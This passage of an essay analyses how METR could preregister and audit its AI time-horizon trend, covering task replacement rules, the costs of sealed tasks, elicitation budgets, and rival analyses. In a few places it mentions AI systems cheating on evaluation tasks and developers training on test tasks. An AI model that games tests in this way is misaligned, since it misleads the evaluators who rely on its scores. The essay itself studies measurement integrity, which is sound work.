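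The choice of scale can matter as much as the number of systems. Costa compared six models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and on MMLU-Pro, its harder successor. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.98 with scores as log-odds, 1.31 as plain percentages, and 1.98 as logarithms of the percentages. An analyst who chose the scale after seeing these results could report either that the new test only shifted scores or that it nearly doubled the differences between models.

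Costa also found that METR supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record. That appears to count 26 systems twice, once for the 50% horizon and once for the 80%, so the share is a little misleading. Still, because few other groups have measured the same systems over several years, there is no second series for checking METR's joins.

### What to commit in advance

The specimen plan for 2027 and 2028 needs a clause on replacing tasks.

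> *Replacement.* Before testing begins, METR will write and time 450 tasks and seal them. A public lottery will divide them into three sets with similar task lengths, and METR will use one set each year. When a leading system's 50% horizon exceeds a quarter of the longest task in use, METR will add longer tasks. Whenever the tasks change, METR will run a fixed panel of at least 16 systems on the old and new suites and fit a straight line to the results on a logarithmic scale. It will join the two series only if the whole 95% interval for the slope lies between 0.85 and 1.15.

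The reserve sets deal with exposure. Because the lottery assigns the tasks, the sets differ only by chance. METR would also have timed people on every set in the same way and during the same period.

A reserve helps much less when systems outgrow the suite. If horizons double every four months, they grow 64-fold in two years, which would take a 12-hour horizon to more than four working months. METR can't realistically time people on many tasks that long in advance, so it needs a rule for adding long tasks later.

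The rule uses a quarter because, on a success curve with a slope of 1, a system with a horizon of 7.5 hours passes 20% of 30-hour tasks, so the suite still contains tasks that it usually fails. Time Horizon 1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon is about 12 hours even after the March correction, would have set off the trigger when METR first published an estimate for it on 20 February 2026, 11 weeks before the warning appeared. Starting work on longer tasks then would have been too late. METR was already working on them in January and needed almost ten months to publish them, during which horizons would have grown more than fivefold. To have new tasks ready in time, METR would have had to start when the leading horizon was about 1.4 hours, which o3 had passed in April 2025. So the trigger should determine when METR introduces longer tasks, and METR has to start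 writing them well before then.

Replacing a suite when a system scores high also creates a small bias, because that system is more likely than others to have been lucky on the old suite. It will tend to do worse on the new one, making progress seem to slow when the suites change. METR can avoid this by leaving that system out of the panel.

Open-weight models are the safest members of a panel because no company can withdraw a downloaded copy, and METR can run reserve tasks on its own machines without sending the tasks to a developer. Costa says that no open-weight system in the audit has a METR horizon, but METR's list of updates records several from 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Costa's claim can therefore be true only of the current suite, if at all. The best open-weight models usually trail the leading closed ones, so the panel also needs closed flagships, which METR should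 run on both suites at the time of the change.

The interval rule allows the two suites to be joined only if the panel gives enough evidence that the slope is close to 1. If they were joined whenever the slope was not significantly different from 1, a small panel would make joining easier, because it can rarely detect a difference. Seven systems as noisy as Costa's could never pass the specimen rule, because their interval is wider than the permitted range of slopes. A panel of 16 systems at the two ends of the capability range would nearly always pass if the true slope were 1. If the panel failed, METR would publish the new suite as a separate series with a new trend line, alongside the panel's results on both suites.

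The plan also needs a list of reasons for removing a task early. METR dropped or revised tasks in January because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong, or systems could easily cheat. These are good reasons, but they change scores in different directions. Removing a task whose scoring rejects correct answers raises a strong system's score, while removing one that is easy to cheat on lowers the score of a system that cheats. METR could limit this effect by having someone who has not seen the results apply the list to every task.

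### Gradual or sudden replacement

Replacing a task suite gradually adds as much chance error in total as replacing it all at once. If a group with N tasks replaces a fraction f of them with others of the same lengths, a system's average score changes by a random amount with variance 2fσ²/N, where σ is the standard deviation of results among tasks of one length. Replacing a fifth of the tasks five times adds a total variance of 2σ²/N, the same as one complete replacement. With 228 tasks and σ at its maximum of 0.5, the standard deviation is 2.1 percentage points for each small replacement and 4.7 for the full one.

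Gradual replacement avoids a long gap like the one between May and November 2026, and recent systems are still available for the panel at each step. But it can bias the trend. If each year's new tasks are slightly easier for current systems than the ones they replace, the errors accumulate in one direction, and each may be too small for a panel to detect. A single large change makes the break obvious and lets the group put all its effort into measuring one link, but the entire comparison between old and new systems then depends on that link.

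How tasks are replaced should depend on why they are being replaced. Exposed tasks can be replaced a few at a time from the sealed reserve. Longer tasks extend the scale into a range where the old suite has no comparable tasks, so it is better to add them rarely, in an announced step, and to keep using the old tasks alongside them. METR's January revision removed tasks, added long ones, and introduced new human times and new software in one step. Only three models were run in all the combinations needed to separate the effects of the tasks from those of the software.

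## What would these commitments cost?

Writing an analysis plan and freezing the code would take METR some weeks of staff time. Sealing a task set would cost far more, because someone has to write the tasks and METR has to pay people to do them before any AI system tries them.

### Timing people on long tasks

METR (2026) valued human work at $150 an hour in a July study of how well AI agents can speed up the training of a small language model. The rate matches a salary of $300,000 a year, which METR considers reasonable for a junior AI researcher. At that rate, having three people attempt each of 100 tasks of 16 hours costs

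100 × 3 × 16 hours × $150 = $720,000

before anyone has written a task. METR may pay less. Lee reports a minimum of $50 an hour, which would reduce the bill to $240,000 without bonuses. Either way, the 4,800 hours are nearly twice the 2,529 that people spent on METR's entire original suite. The sum also assumes that everyone succeeds. If half the attempts fail, METR needs six attempts on average to get three successful times, and the cost could double.

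This expense has already influenced which tasks METR uses. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's explanation that very few of its tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because human completion times for such tasks would cost more to collect. When one mistake ruins an attempt, more people fail, and METR pays for hours that yield no completion time. A single mistake often does more damage in real work than in METR's tasks.

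Timing three people on each of the 26 long tasks for which METR has only estimates would cost between $31,000 (if every task took eight hours, at $50 an hour) and $351,000 (if every task took 30 hours, at $150). Lee suspects that it would be hard to recruit people for much longer tasks. One attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to make time for it. Someone who could spare ten hours a week would need 16 weeks, and at one doubling every four months, the horizons of leading systems would almost double in that time.

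Timing costs also rise as AI systems improve, because they are proportional to task length. If METR wanted 100 tasks each year at the limit of what leading systems can do, the cost would rise from $720,000 in the first year to about $5.8 million in the second.

More accurate human times would be poor value for estimating a long-run doubling time. ErnestScribbler found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%, so perfect times would narrow them by only about 12%. Adding long tasks would help more with the newest systems. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20.

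In a July study, METR tried a cheaper way to estimate how long tasks take people. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people had made 82 record-setting improvements. METR interviewed two contributors and had a language model estimate the hours behind each improvement from the code and discussions. On the six improvements that the contributors described in detail, the model's total was about 37% too low, and it estimated about 7 hours for one that had taken 40.

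Errors of this size can distort a trend. The study's main result is an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become better value than an AI agent. METR calculated it under three assumptions about what people would charge for a 1% speed-up.

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 | 0.75 |
| $2,500 (METR's estimate) | $3,300 | $2,300 | 1.4 |
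| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 | 1.5 |

METR notes that the ranking of the models is roughly the same in all three cases. But a growth rate depends on the ratio between the models, which doubles from the first case to the last.

### Writing, running and losing the tasks

Writing a hard task can cost more than timing it. According to the website Digital Applied (2026), each problem in FrontierMath's Tier 4 came from a research project that took a mathematics professor or postdoc several weeks. If "several" means three and the time is worth $150 an hour, each problem took $18,000 of work and the original 50 took $900,000. Epoch AI later removed seven, or $126,000 of work, and corrected another 12. Software tasks are probably quicker to write. At one week each, or $6,000, 100 would cost $600,000.

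The cost of running AI systems on the tasks is harder to predict. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their own 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. At that rate, a run on a 16-hour task would cost $72. Six runs on each of 100 such tasks would cost $43,200 per system, or $432,000 for ten systems, and more if failed runs use up their whole budget.

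Some tasks cost far more. In the speedrun study, METR spent up to $10,000 on a single run over five days, and the agents' experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. Six hundred runs at that price would cost $6 million per system. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark in September whose cost falls between these extremes. It contains 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Nearly every attempt ran out of budget, so testing one model cost roughly $20,000.

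Testing also takes staff time. The roughly 1,000 runs that METR makes for each model could in theory finish in a day, but in practice the work takes at least one to two weeks. The specimen plan requires testing a panel of 16 systems whenever the tasks change, which would take 16 to 32 weeks if METR tested one system at a time.

Releasing sealed tasks uses up some of this investment. If each task costs $13,200 to write and time, releasing 20 out of 100 each year for outsiders to check means spending $264,000 a year on replacements. Public problems can run out sooner. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of its 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Epoch can drop the problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. Dropping all 17 would make the margin of error on a score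 about 15% wider. No model that Epoch had tested by then had training data recent enough to require this.

A sealed set would probably become too easy for the leading systems before disclosure used it up. If METR seals a set of 16-hour tasks when the leading system has a 16-hour horizon, and horizons double every four months, the leader's pass rate on those tasks would rise from 50% to 89% after a year and 98% after two (on a success curve with a slope of 1). Two reserve sets of 16-hour tasks, which would cost $1.32 million each to write and time, would be of little use for measuring the leaders by the time METR opened them, but would still be useful for measuring systems that trail by a year or more.

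### Who pays

METR gets most of its money from private philanthropies, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* AI companies give it free computing credits, but no money, in exchange for help with testing their models. Credits can cover the AI runs but not the people who write and do the tasks, and those people account for most of the cost of sealing. METR would have to raise that money from donors, who could also spend it on other safety work.

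A company that pays for tasks may want to own them, as OpenAI owns most of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement for a later benchmark, a set of open problems, instead credits a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation.

Several measuring groups could also share a pool of tasks. Five groups splitting the $1.32 million for one set would pay $264,000 each. However, more people would have access to the secret tasks. A poor selection of tasks would also bias all five trends in the same way, so agreement between the groups would be weaker evidence than it seemed.

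### What a plan costs

If METR spent four staff weeks writing the plan and four testing the program on simulated data, the work would cost $48,000 at $150 an hour. Another two weeks for outsiders to review the plan and later compare it with the results would add $12,000. Two weeks is probably generous, since Goldacre and colleagues needed at most seven hours to check a clinical trial against its register entry.

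For *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* (2022), Alexandra Sarafoglou and colleagues surveyed 355 researchers, 299 of whom had preregistered a study. Most respondents thought preregistration improved the quality of their projects, but they criticised the added stress and longer duration. Most of those who had preregistered a study thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, while most of those who had not did not expect this. The survey asked for opinions and did not measure hours, and people who like preregistration may have been more willing to answer.

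Economists disagree about how detailed a plan should be. In *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans* (2015), Benjamin Olken accepted that plans greatly reduce data mining if researchers have to report everything they planned, but he worried about the effort of planning for results that never occur. In many economics papers, each finding determines the next question, so a complete plan has to cover every branch. Ten successive yes-or-no findings create 1,024 possible paths, and the researchers will follow only one.

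Lucas Coffman and Muriel Niederle argued in the same year that analysis plans have limited benefits where other teams can repeat a study. In their analysis, three to five replications correct even very inaccurate beliefs, including when some replicators are modestly biased. They would rather put effort into rewarding replication than into plans.

Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues argued in *In Praise of Moderation* (2020) that filling in the fields of the economists' trial register usually gives researchers the main benefits of a plan. They also argued that demanding strict adherence to a detailed plan could discourage people from running some experiments or reporting interesting observations. They thought more detail was worthwhile when subgroup results are especially important or when someone involved in the study has a vested interest in the result.

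These objections have less force against a plan for METR's trend. Such a plan would have few branches of the kind Olken describes, because METR repeats the same calculation for each new system. Outsiders can rerun METR's analysis, but replication is difficult because they do not have its private tasks. There are also clear vested interests, since AI companies compete over their models' time horizons and supply METR's computing credits. Brodeur and colleagues later found less p-hacking only in studies with a complete plan, which is evidence against relying on a short register entry.

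### Weaker elicitation under a fixed budget

Setting a spending limit in the plan may lead researchers to underestimate what a system can do. With GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI solved two of the 68 Erdős problems under its $300 limit. It then tried again with larger budgets and different agent setups, and solved three more. The successful attempts at those three cost between $363 and $1,384 each.

A fixed spending limit can also change the slope of a trend, because newer systems make better use of extra money. In the speedrun study, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress however much METR spent, while the gains of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept growing into the thousands of dollars. A $500 limit would have cut off some of the newer three's progress, making improvement across systems look slower than it was.

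Kwa and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by setting token limits high enough for success rates to level off. METR (2026) points out in a July note on measures of model ability that a score measured this way is not well defined if performance never levels off. Any dollar limit also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices, up 62% from September.

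There is still a good argument for a fixed spending limit. The philosopher Toby Ord asks whether the cost of running AI agents is growing faster than their time horizons. If so, part of METR's trend reflects higher spending, and leading systems are becoming less competitive with human workers. Redwood Research disagrees, finding that the 3% ratio has not risen as capabilities improved. A trend measured at constant spending would not depend on who is right, although it would answer a narrower question.

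METR could meet both needs by setting a high limit and recording what each system had finished after $30, $300 and $3,000. This would cost no more than the $3,000 runs alone. The results for the smaller amounts would be approximate, because a system that knows it has $300 may work differently from one that has spent the first $300 of a larger budget.

### Mistakes, surprises and delay

If METR finds a mistake in the frozen program, it can quickly rerun corrected code on saved results, and the amendment rule lets it publish both the original and corrected figures. Mistakes in sealed tasks are harder to fix. If only the scoring code is wrong, METR can re-score the saved runs. If the instructions are wrong, every system has to try the task again, and developers may have withdrawn some of the systems by then.

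New kinds of work can also make a plan outdated. METR's November 2026 update included tasks that only people could score. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. A plan written a year earlier for automatically scored software tasks would not have covered this result, one of the more informative in the update. Kinniment and colleagues list 11 contributors, and METR has about 30 people. If the plan had committed the same people to sealing and linking task sets, they might not have had time to try the new tasks.

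The usual answer is to publish exploratory work alongside the registered series, as Epoch did with the Erdős problems. It reported Astra's score as 3%, from the fixed run, and listed the five problems solved across all attempts in a separate table, which it said was not a benchmark result. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, about 11 times as much as the fixed run. Outsiders can also explore more cheaply if METR keeps publishing its data. Nguyen and Fithian used that data to find the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, which a frozen logistic curve would have missed.

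Delay matters because governments and companies are making decisions now. METR published its study of Anthropic on 5 November, after an 11-week investigation. By then, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive had called for a voluntary global slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported and Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump opposed. An estimate withheld until 2029 would be no use in that debate.

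The investigation also covered three models that finished training between July and October but had not been released. The specimen plan counts only public versions, so METR would have had to report the unreleased models separately.

Most of the delay comes before the first result, while METR writes the plan and times the tasks. After that, frozen code should make each update faster, because METR will no longer have to choose a method. If hiding the systems' identities from reviewers added two weeks to each measurement, horizons would grow by about 8% in the meantime, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in any single estimate. METR could reduce the initial delay by registering the plan for its existing suite at once and sealing new tasks later.

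### The cheap version and the full version

The table combines these estimates for a plan covering ten systems. The staff weeks and the cost of writing tasks are assumptions, and every hour of human work costs $150.

| Item | Plan and frozen code | Plan, code and sealed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and tested program | $48,000 | $48,000 |
| Outside review and audit | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Writing 100 tasks of 16 hours | – | $600,000 |
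| Timing three people on each | – | $720,000 |
| AI runs on the new tasks | – | $432,000 |
| Two reserve sets | – | $2,640,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $4,452,000 |

The full version costs about 74 times as much, or 30 times without the reserve sets. These figures overstate the cost of the commitments, because METR needs new long tasks whether or not it seals them. Sealing adds only the costs of the reserve sets, replacing disclosed tasks, and extra security.

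The cheaper version, at $60,000, would have METR fix in advance the starting year and the treatment of cheating, the two choices that have changed its published results the most. It would not stop developers from training on the tasks or stop METR from choosing tasks that favour one kind of system. It could also include a published hash of the existing private tasks, which costs almost nothing.

The next purchase should be human times for the 26 long tasks that lack them, at up to $351,000. These times would improve the part of the scale where the newest systems are now, and METR already has the tasks. After that, one sealed set makes sense if its tasks are well above the leading system's horizon when METR seals them. The reserve sets are the easiest to drop, since they make up more than half of the total cost and leading systems would soon pass nearly all of their tasks.

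## What would stay in doubt, and can rival analyses settle it?

If METR paid for all of this, kept every commitment and published its doubling time on 1 March 2029, nobody could fairly accuse it of changing its method to suit the result. But most critics of METR's chart have other objections, about what a time horizon means.

### What the plan's authors already know

A plan written in January 2027 can protect only later results, and only imperfectly, because its writers already know how each method treats recent systems, and the next systems will probably behave similarly. Barry's tests for METR (2026) showed that reasonable alternatives to METR's success curve mostly lower the newest horizons. Someone who registers METR's curve for 2027 can therefore expect a faster trend than the alternatives would give, as long as the leading systems are again near the end of the suite. METR could guard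 against this by asking one person who expects fast progress and one who expects slow progress to agree on the plan.

### Does human time measure difficulty?

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian split this condition into two. Human time should predict which tasks a system fails, and a given increase in human time should mean the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale.

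Human time predicts failure well on METR's software tasks, but less well elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite a low correlation that METR found on video understanding tasks, and a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues with a similar result across a broad range of paid work. In a January note for METR, Thomas Kwa adds an example from software. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price should roughly track the hours it takes, but it does not correlate with the systems' success rate. Kwa writes that he still doesn't know why.

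Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming at any temperature, but we can't say that a benchmark point or a doubling of the time horizon is the same gain in capability at every level. Claude Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to time horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

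Lewis proposes instead that the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability. The exponential on METR's chart would then describe how people complete tasks, while AI ability rose roughly linearly. He also finds that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to roughly the same increase, about six percentage points, in the raw share of METR's tasks that a system passes.

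This objection does not affect forecasts of when systems will reach month-long tasks, which need only the horizon, whatever its relation to capability. The claim that AI progress has sped up does need equal steps, and Lewis suspects that the acceleration of 2024 is partly an artefact. METR's suite combines single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds with longer tasks that have many steps. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes it 54% of the time. The same small improvement therefore raises scores much more on the long tasks, and METR's trend steepens at about the point where leading systems moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

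Lewis thinks Epoch AI's index may have a similar fault, because benchmarks released since 2024 separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. If so, the two measures do not corroborate each other. He calls this evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would produce the same pattern. A plan limited to 2027 and 2028 would avoid this join, because every leading system is now far above it. The longer tasks that METR added in November could create another.

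### Do the tasks resemble real work?

Nathan Witkin's essay in Transformer relies largely on METR's own account of its tasks. A program scores them, no other agents take part, resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake seldom matters, and the environment changes only when the system changes it. Kwa and colleagues also rated their tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" they expected to find in real work. On the messier half, no system passed more than 30% of its attempts. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main result.

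METR concedes most of the premise. In his note, Kwa points out that a company can train its systems on any task that a program can score. To avoid overstating real-world ability, METR would therefore need tasks more realistic than the companies' own training exercises, and Kwa considers these hard to make. METR also says that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, one of the open-ended tasks in METR's November update. METR still defends the long-run rate of improvement on software and research tasks, which Kwa expects to hold up better than any single time horizon.

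This defence works if the gap between test tasks and real ones stays constant. If companies train ever more heavily on tasks that a program can score, the gap will widen and METR's trend will overstate how fast AI is improving at real tasks.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect system would succeed on only 98% of them, and its 99% horizon would be zero. The 80% horizon is easier to measure, but Jonas Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that METR's figures for it are about ten times too high because its curve ignores how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. Moss finds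 that correcting this moves forecast dates by no more than about a year, because it lowers the estimated horizons of old and new systems alike.

The best evidence on real work comes from AI companies. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from Epoch's index are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap arises because METR defines task length by the time taken by people who are new to a project. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than hired testers on tasks from METR's code. Adjusting for that difference would leave a gap of three or four times.

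Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, which would make METR's slope a poor guide to real work. Whether the gap is growing depends on the success rate. OpenAI reports that its agents' estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve through the middle of those two ranges gives the following horizons.

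| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 5 months |
| 80% time horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 19 months |

At 50% success, the horizon on real work grew almost as fast as METR's. At 80% it hardly grew, because agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. Each curve has only two points, and the 80% figures depend on extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam and METR can both be right about their own numbers, and that the real-world trend depends on how often a user needs the agent to succeed.

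### One group and the people it timed

By Costa's count, METR produced most of the quantitative results in the public record, so there are few independent checks on its methods. Witkin's strongest objection is about the testers whose completion times define the scale. METR recruited the 140 testers mainly through its employees' professional contacts and got about three successful completion times per task. It paid them by the hour, so slower workers earned more.

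The pay scheme also included bonuses that discouraged dawdling. The fastest person on a task received a bonus equal to the full hourly rate multiplied by everyone's average time. On a task that averages four hours at $50 an hour, an extra hour earns $50 and may lose a $200 bonus. Dawdling that lengthened every task by the same proportion would not affect the doubling time anyway. The small, connected sample is a more serious problem. Kwa answers that METR made reasonable choices and that consistency matters most. This is a fair defence of the slope, but not of statements such as "AI can do what takes a skilled person 12 hours".

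Disputes are much harder to settle without public data, as METR's study of Anthropic shows. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from settling the disagreement, and Infobae reports that METR admitted the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal. For time horizons, by contrast, METR publishes the result of every run.

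### What outsiders found in the open data

Nguyen and Fithian used those results for 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. Their starting point was a version of METR's curve that Barry had tried, with one slope β for all systems:

log-odds of success = α − β log₂ t

Here α is a system's ability and t is the human time. This version assumes that difficulty rises linearly with log₂ t. Nguyen and Fithian's Model 1 replaces log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a smooth curve that never falls, is fitted to the data, and is the same for every system.

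Model 2 gives each task its own difficulty θ:

log-odds of success = α − βθ, with θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

Model 2 allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, and tasks from one family to be hard or easy together. It also allows a system's runs on the same task to tend toward the same outcome. In METR's data, a system's runs on a given task all pass or all fail in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if runs were independent.

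To compare the models, they divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model on four groups, and predicted the fifth. They calculated four scores under three ways of weighting the tasks, for 12 comparisons. The Brier score and the log score measure the accuracy of the predicted probabilities, and the log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The other two directly measure the accuracy of the 50% and 80% horizons. For the 50% horizon, a model loses points whenever a system passes a task longer than the system's estimated horizon or fails a shorter one. The shared-slope curve beat METR's published curve on 11 of the 12 comparisons, and Models 1 and 2 both beat the shared-slope curve on all 12.

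Most of the gain comes from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. These lie in the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where a straight line fits poorly. Some of the new estimates for these systems are outside METR's confidence intervals. The three curves nearly coincide for the strongest systems.

The growth trend also holds in Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis. They fitted every model without release dates, so the method does not force the horizons to grow exponentially. When they rescaled the abilities from Model 2 to METR's units, they got almost exactly METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's curve may therefore be a good measure of general ability on its suite but a poorer measure of the human completion time at which a system succeeds half the time.

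### Would a curve frozen in 2025 have been worse?

A plan frozen in 2025 would have kept METR's separate slope for each system, which predicted less accurately than one alternative in early 2026 and two better ones in October. Kwa had already written that a flexible curve would be preferable, but that METR had too few tasks to fit one and wanted a method that people could easily understand. Barry's flexible curves, which differed between systems, did no better than a single slope shared by all systems. Nguyen and Fithian improved the predictions by using one flexible curve for all systems. They worked from published data, so a freeze would not have stopped them, but it would have kept their improvement out of METR's headline results.

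The doubling time changes less. The flat stretch hardly affects the leading systems of 2026, but the separate slopes do, shortening the doubling time from 113 days to 97 in the two-system illustration.

Choosing a curve by its performance on held-out data also has a weakness. Nguyen and Fithian predicted results on task families left out of the fitting, but those families came from the same suite and were attempted by the same 26 systems, and they could look at all the data while designing the models. The flat stretch may partly reflect which 2-to-30-minute tasks METR happened to collect. A stricter test would freeze Model 2 today and score its predictions on tasks and systems that appear later. Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could flatten or steepen again beyond 30 hours, where they have no data.

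METR could get most of both benefits by registering the rule for choosing a curve instead of the curve itself. Each January it would fit a fixed list of curves, to which outsiders could add, and test them on left-out task families. It would adopt a new curve only if that curve predicted those families better by a set margin. It would then recalculate the whole series and publish it alongside the doubling time under the old curve. Without the margin, noise could decide a near tie and change the newest horizon by a third.

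### Running every reasonable analysis

The psychologist Sara Steegen, Andrew Gelman and two colleagues proposed the multiverse analysis in 2016. The analyst lists every defensible option for each decision, runs all the combinations and reports all the results. They tried it on the study of fertility and voting whose rule for fertile days Gelman and Loken had questioned, and the p-values varied widely. Specification-curve analysis, which Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson published in 2020, sorts the estimates from lowest to highest and shows which options produced each one. The analyst then tests whether the curve as a whole could have come from data with no effect.

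A multiverse analysis for METR would need to estimate the same quantity in every version, so trends with different starting years would belong in separate multiverses. Three weighting rules, four success curves, three treatments of failed human attempts and the choice of whether to correct for noise make 72 analyses. Kwa says that METR's full calculation takes about 300,000 curve fits, mostly for the confidence intervals. If each fit took a hundredth of a second, all 72 analyses would take about 60 hours on one processor core.

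The spread would show how much these choices matter in combination, which separate checks can miss. It would not be a confidence interval, because the 72 analyses are not a random sample. Listing five nearly identical curves, for example, would count that type of curve five times. All 72 would also use the same tasks, human times and runs, so they could give similar results and still be wrong. Registering the list of options in advance would at least prevent a group from dropping those that gave awkward results.

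### Many teams, one question

A multiverse covers only the options its authors think of. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) instead gave 29 teams the same records and let each team choose its own analysis of whether football referees were more likely to show red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, a slight effect in the opposite direction, to 2.93. The teams' expertise and prior beliefs did not explain the differences.

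Moss, ErnestScribbler, Lewis, and Nguyen and Fithian have all reanalysed METR's public data, which amounts to an informal many-analyst study. But each chose their own question, so their results do not show how far competent teams would disagree about one doubling time. A formal study would fix the estimand, give every team the same files, and collect their answers before any team saw another's. It would be best to use METR's results on a new suite, because everyone already knows the January figures and could steer towards them.

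Even 29 good teams cannot answer a question if the data lack the necessary information. The philosopher Toby Ord first suggested that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing per minute of human-equivalent work, then concluded in 2026 that the chance falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a typical horizon curve is compatible with a constant, falling or rising chance of failure, because differences in difficulty between tasks can produce the same shape. Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. In one of Zhao's examples, three agents have the same horizon curve and each passes half of all attempts at tasks of a given length, but their chances of passing the same task twice are 33%, 36% and 43%.

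Applied to METR's runs, the method suggests a rising chance of failure for five leading systems on the first suite. On the second suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The conclusion also depends on assumptions that the data cannot verify. Zhao says that only experiments with the same task at several lengths can distinguish a rising risk from a loose link between human time and difficulty. Any extrapolation to month-long tasks assumes an answer to this question.

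### Hiding the answer from the analysts

Physicists use blind analysis to stop themselves from checking a surprising result harder than an expected one. In *Hide results to seek the truth* (2015), Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommend it to other sciences. A colleague or a program alters the data, for example by adding a secret number to every measurement. The analysts use the altered data to find bugs and settle their method, then remove the alteration and publish the result, whatever it is.

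To hide the true doubling time from the analysis team, someone outside it should multiply each system's horizon by a secret factor that grows or shrinks steadily with release date. If the true doubling time were 120 days and the factor doubled or halved no faster than once every 400 days, the team would see a doubling time between 92 and 171 days. They could still see an outlier or a badly fitting curve, but they could not tell whether a correction brought the trend closer to the one they expected.

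Unlike preregistration, this can work after the data exist, provided the analysts have not seen them. It suits a revision of the task suite, when METR measures many systems at once and decides which tasks to repair, but is poorly suited to single releases because METR publishes each horizon soon after measuring it. A tilt also does not blind the staff who read transcripts for cheating.

### Which doubts each method reaches

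None of these methods adds new tasks or new people. A second group would have to write its own tasks, time its own testers and measure the same systems, which would cost about $1.75 million for 100 tasks of 16 hours and ten systems. Open data makes such a replication easier to check but does not replace it. METR has also not released all its data. Moss lacked the raw human times, and ErnestScribbler has had to ask METR for more data on its testers.

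| Doubt | Plan, frozen code, sealed tasks | Multiverse | Many analysts | Blind analysis | Open data | Second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR adjusts the method to suit the result | prevents | exposes | exposes | prevents | exposes | exposes |
| The plan's authors know which way a method leans | no | exposes | exposes | no | exposes | partly |
| The success curve is wrong | no | if listed | exposes | no | exposes | partly |
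| Human time is a loose measure of difficulty for AI | no | no | partly | no | partly | partly |
| METR's tasks or testers are unusual | no | no | no | no | partly | exposes |
| The scale has no equal steps | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| The tasks do not resemble real work | no | no | no | no | partly | only with realistic tasks |

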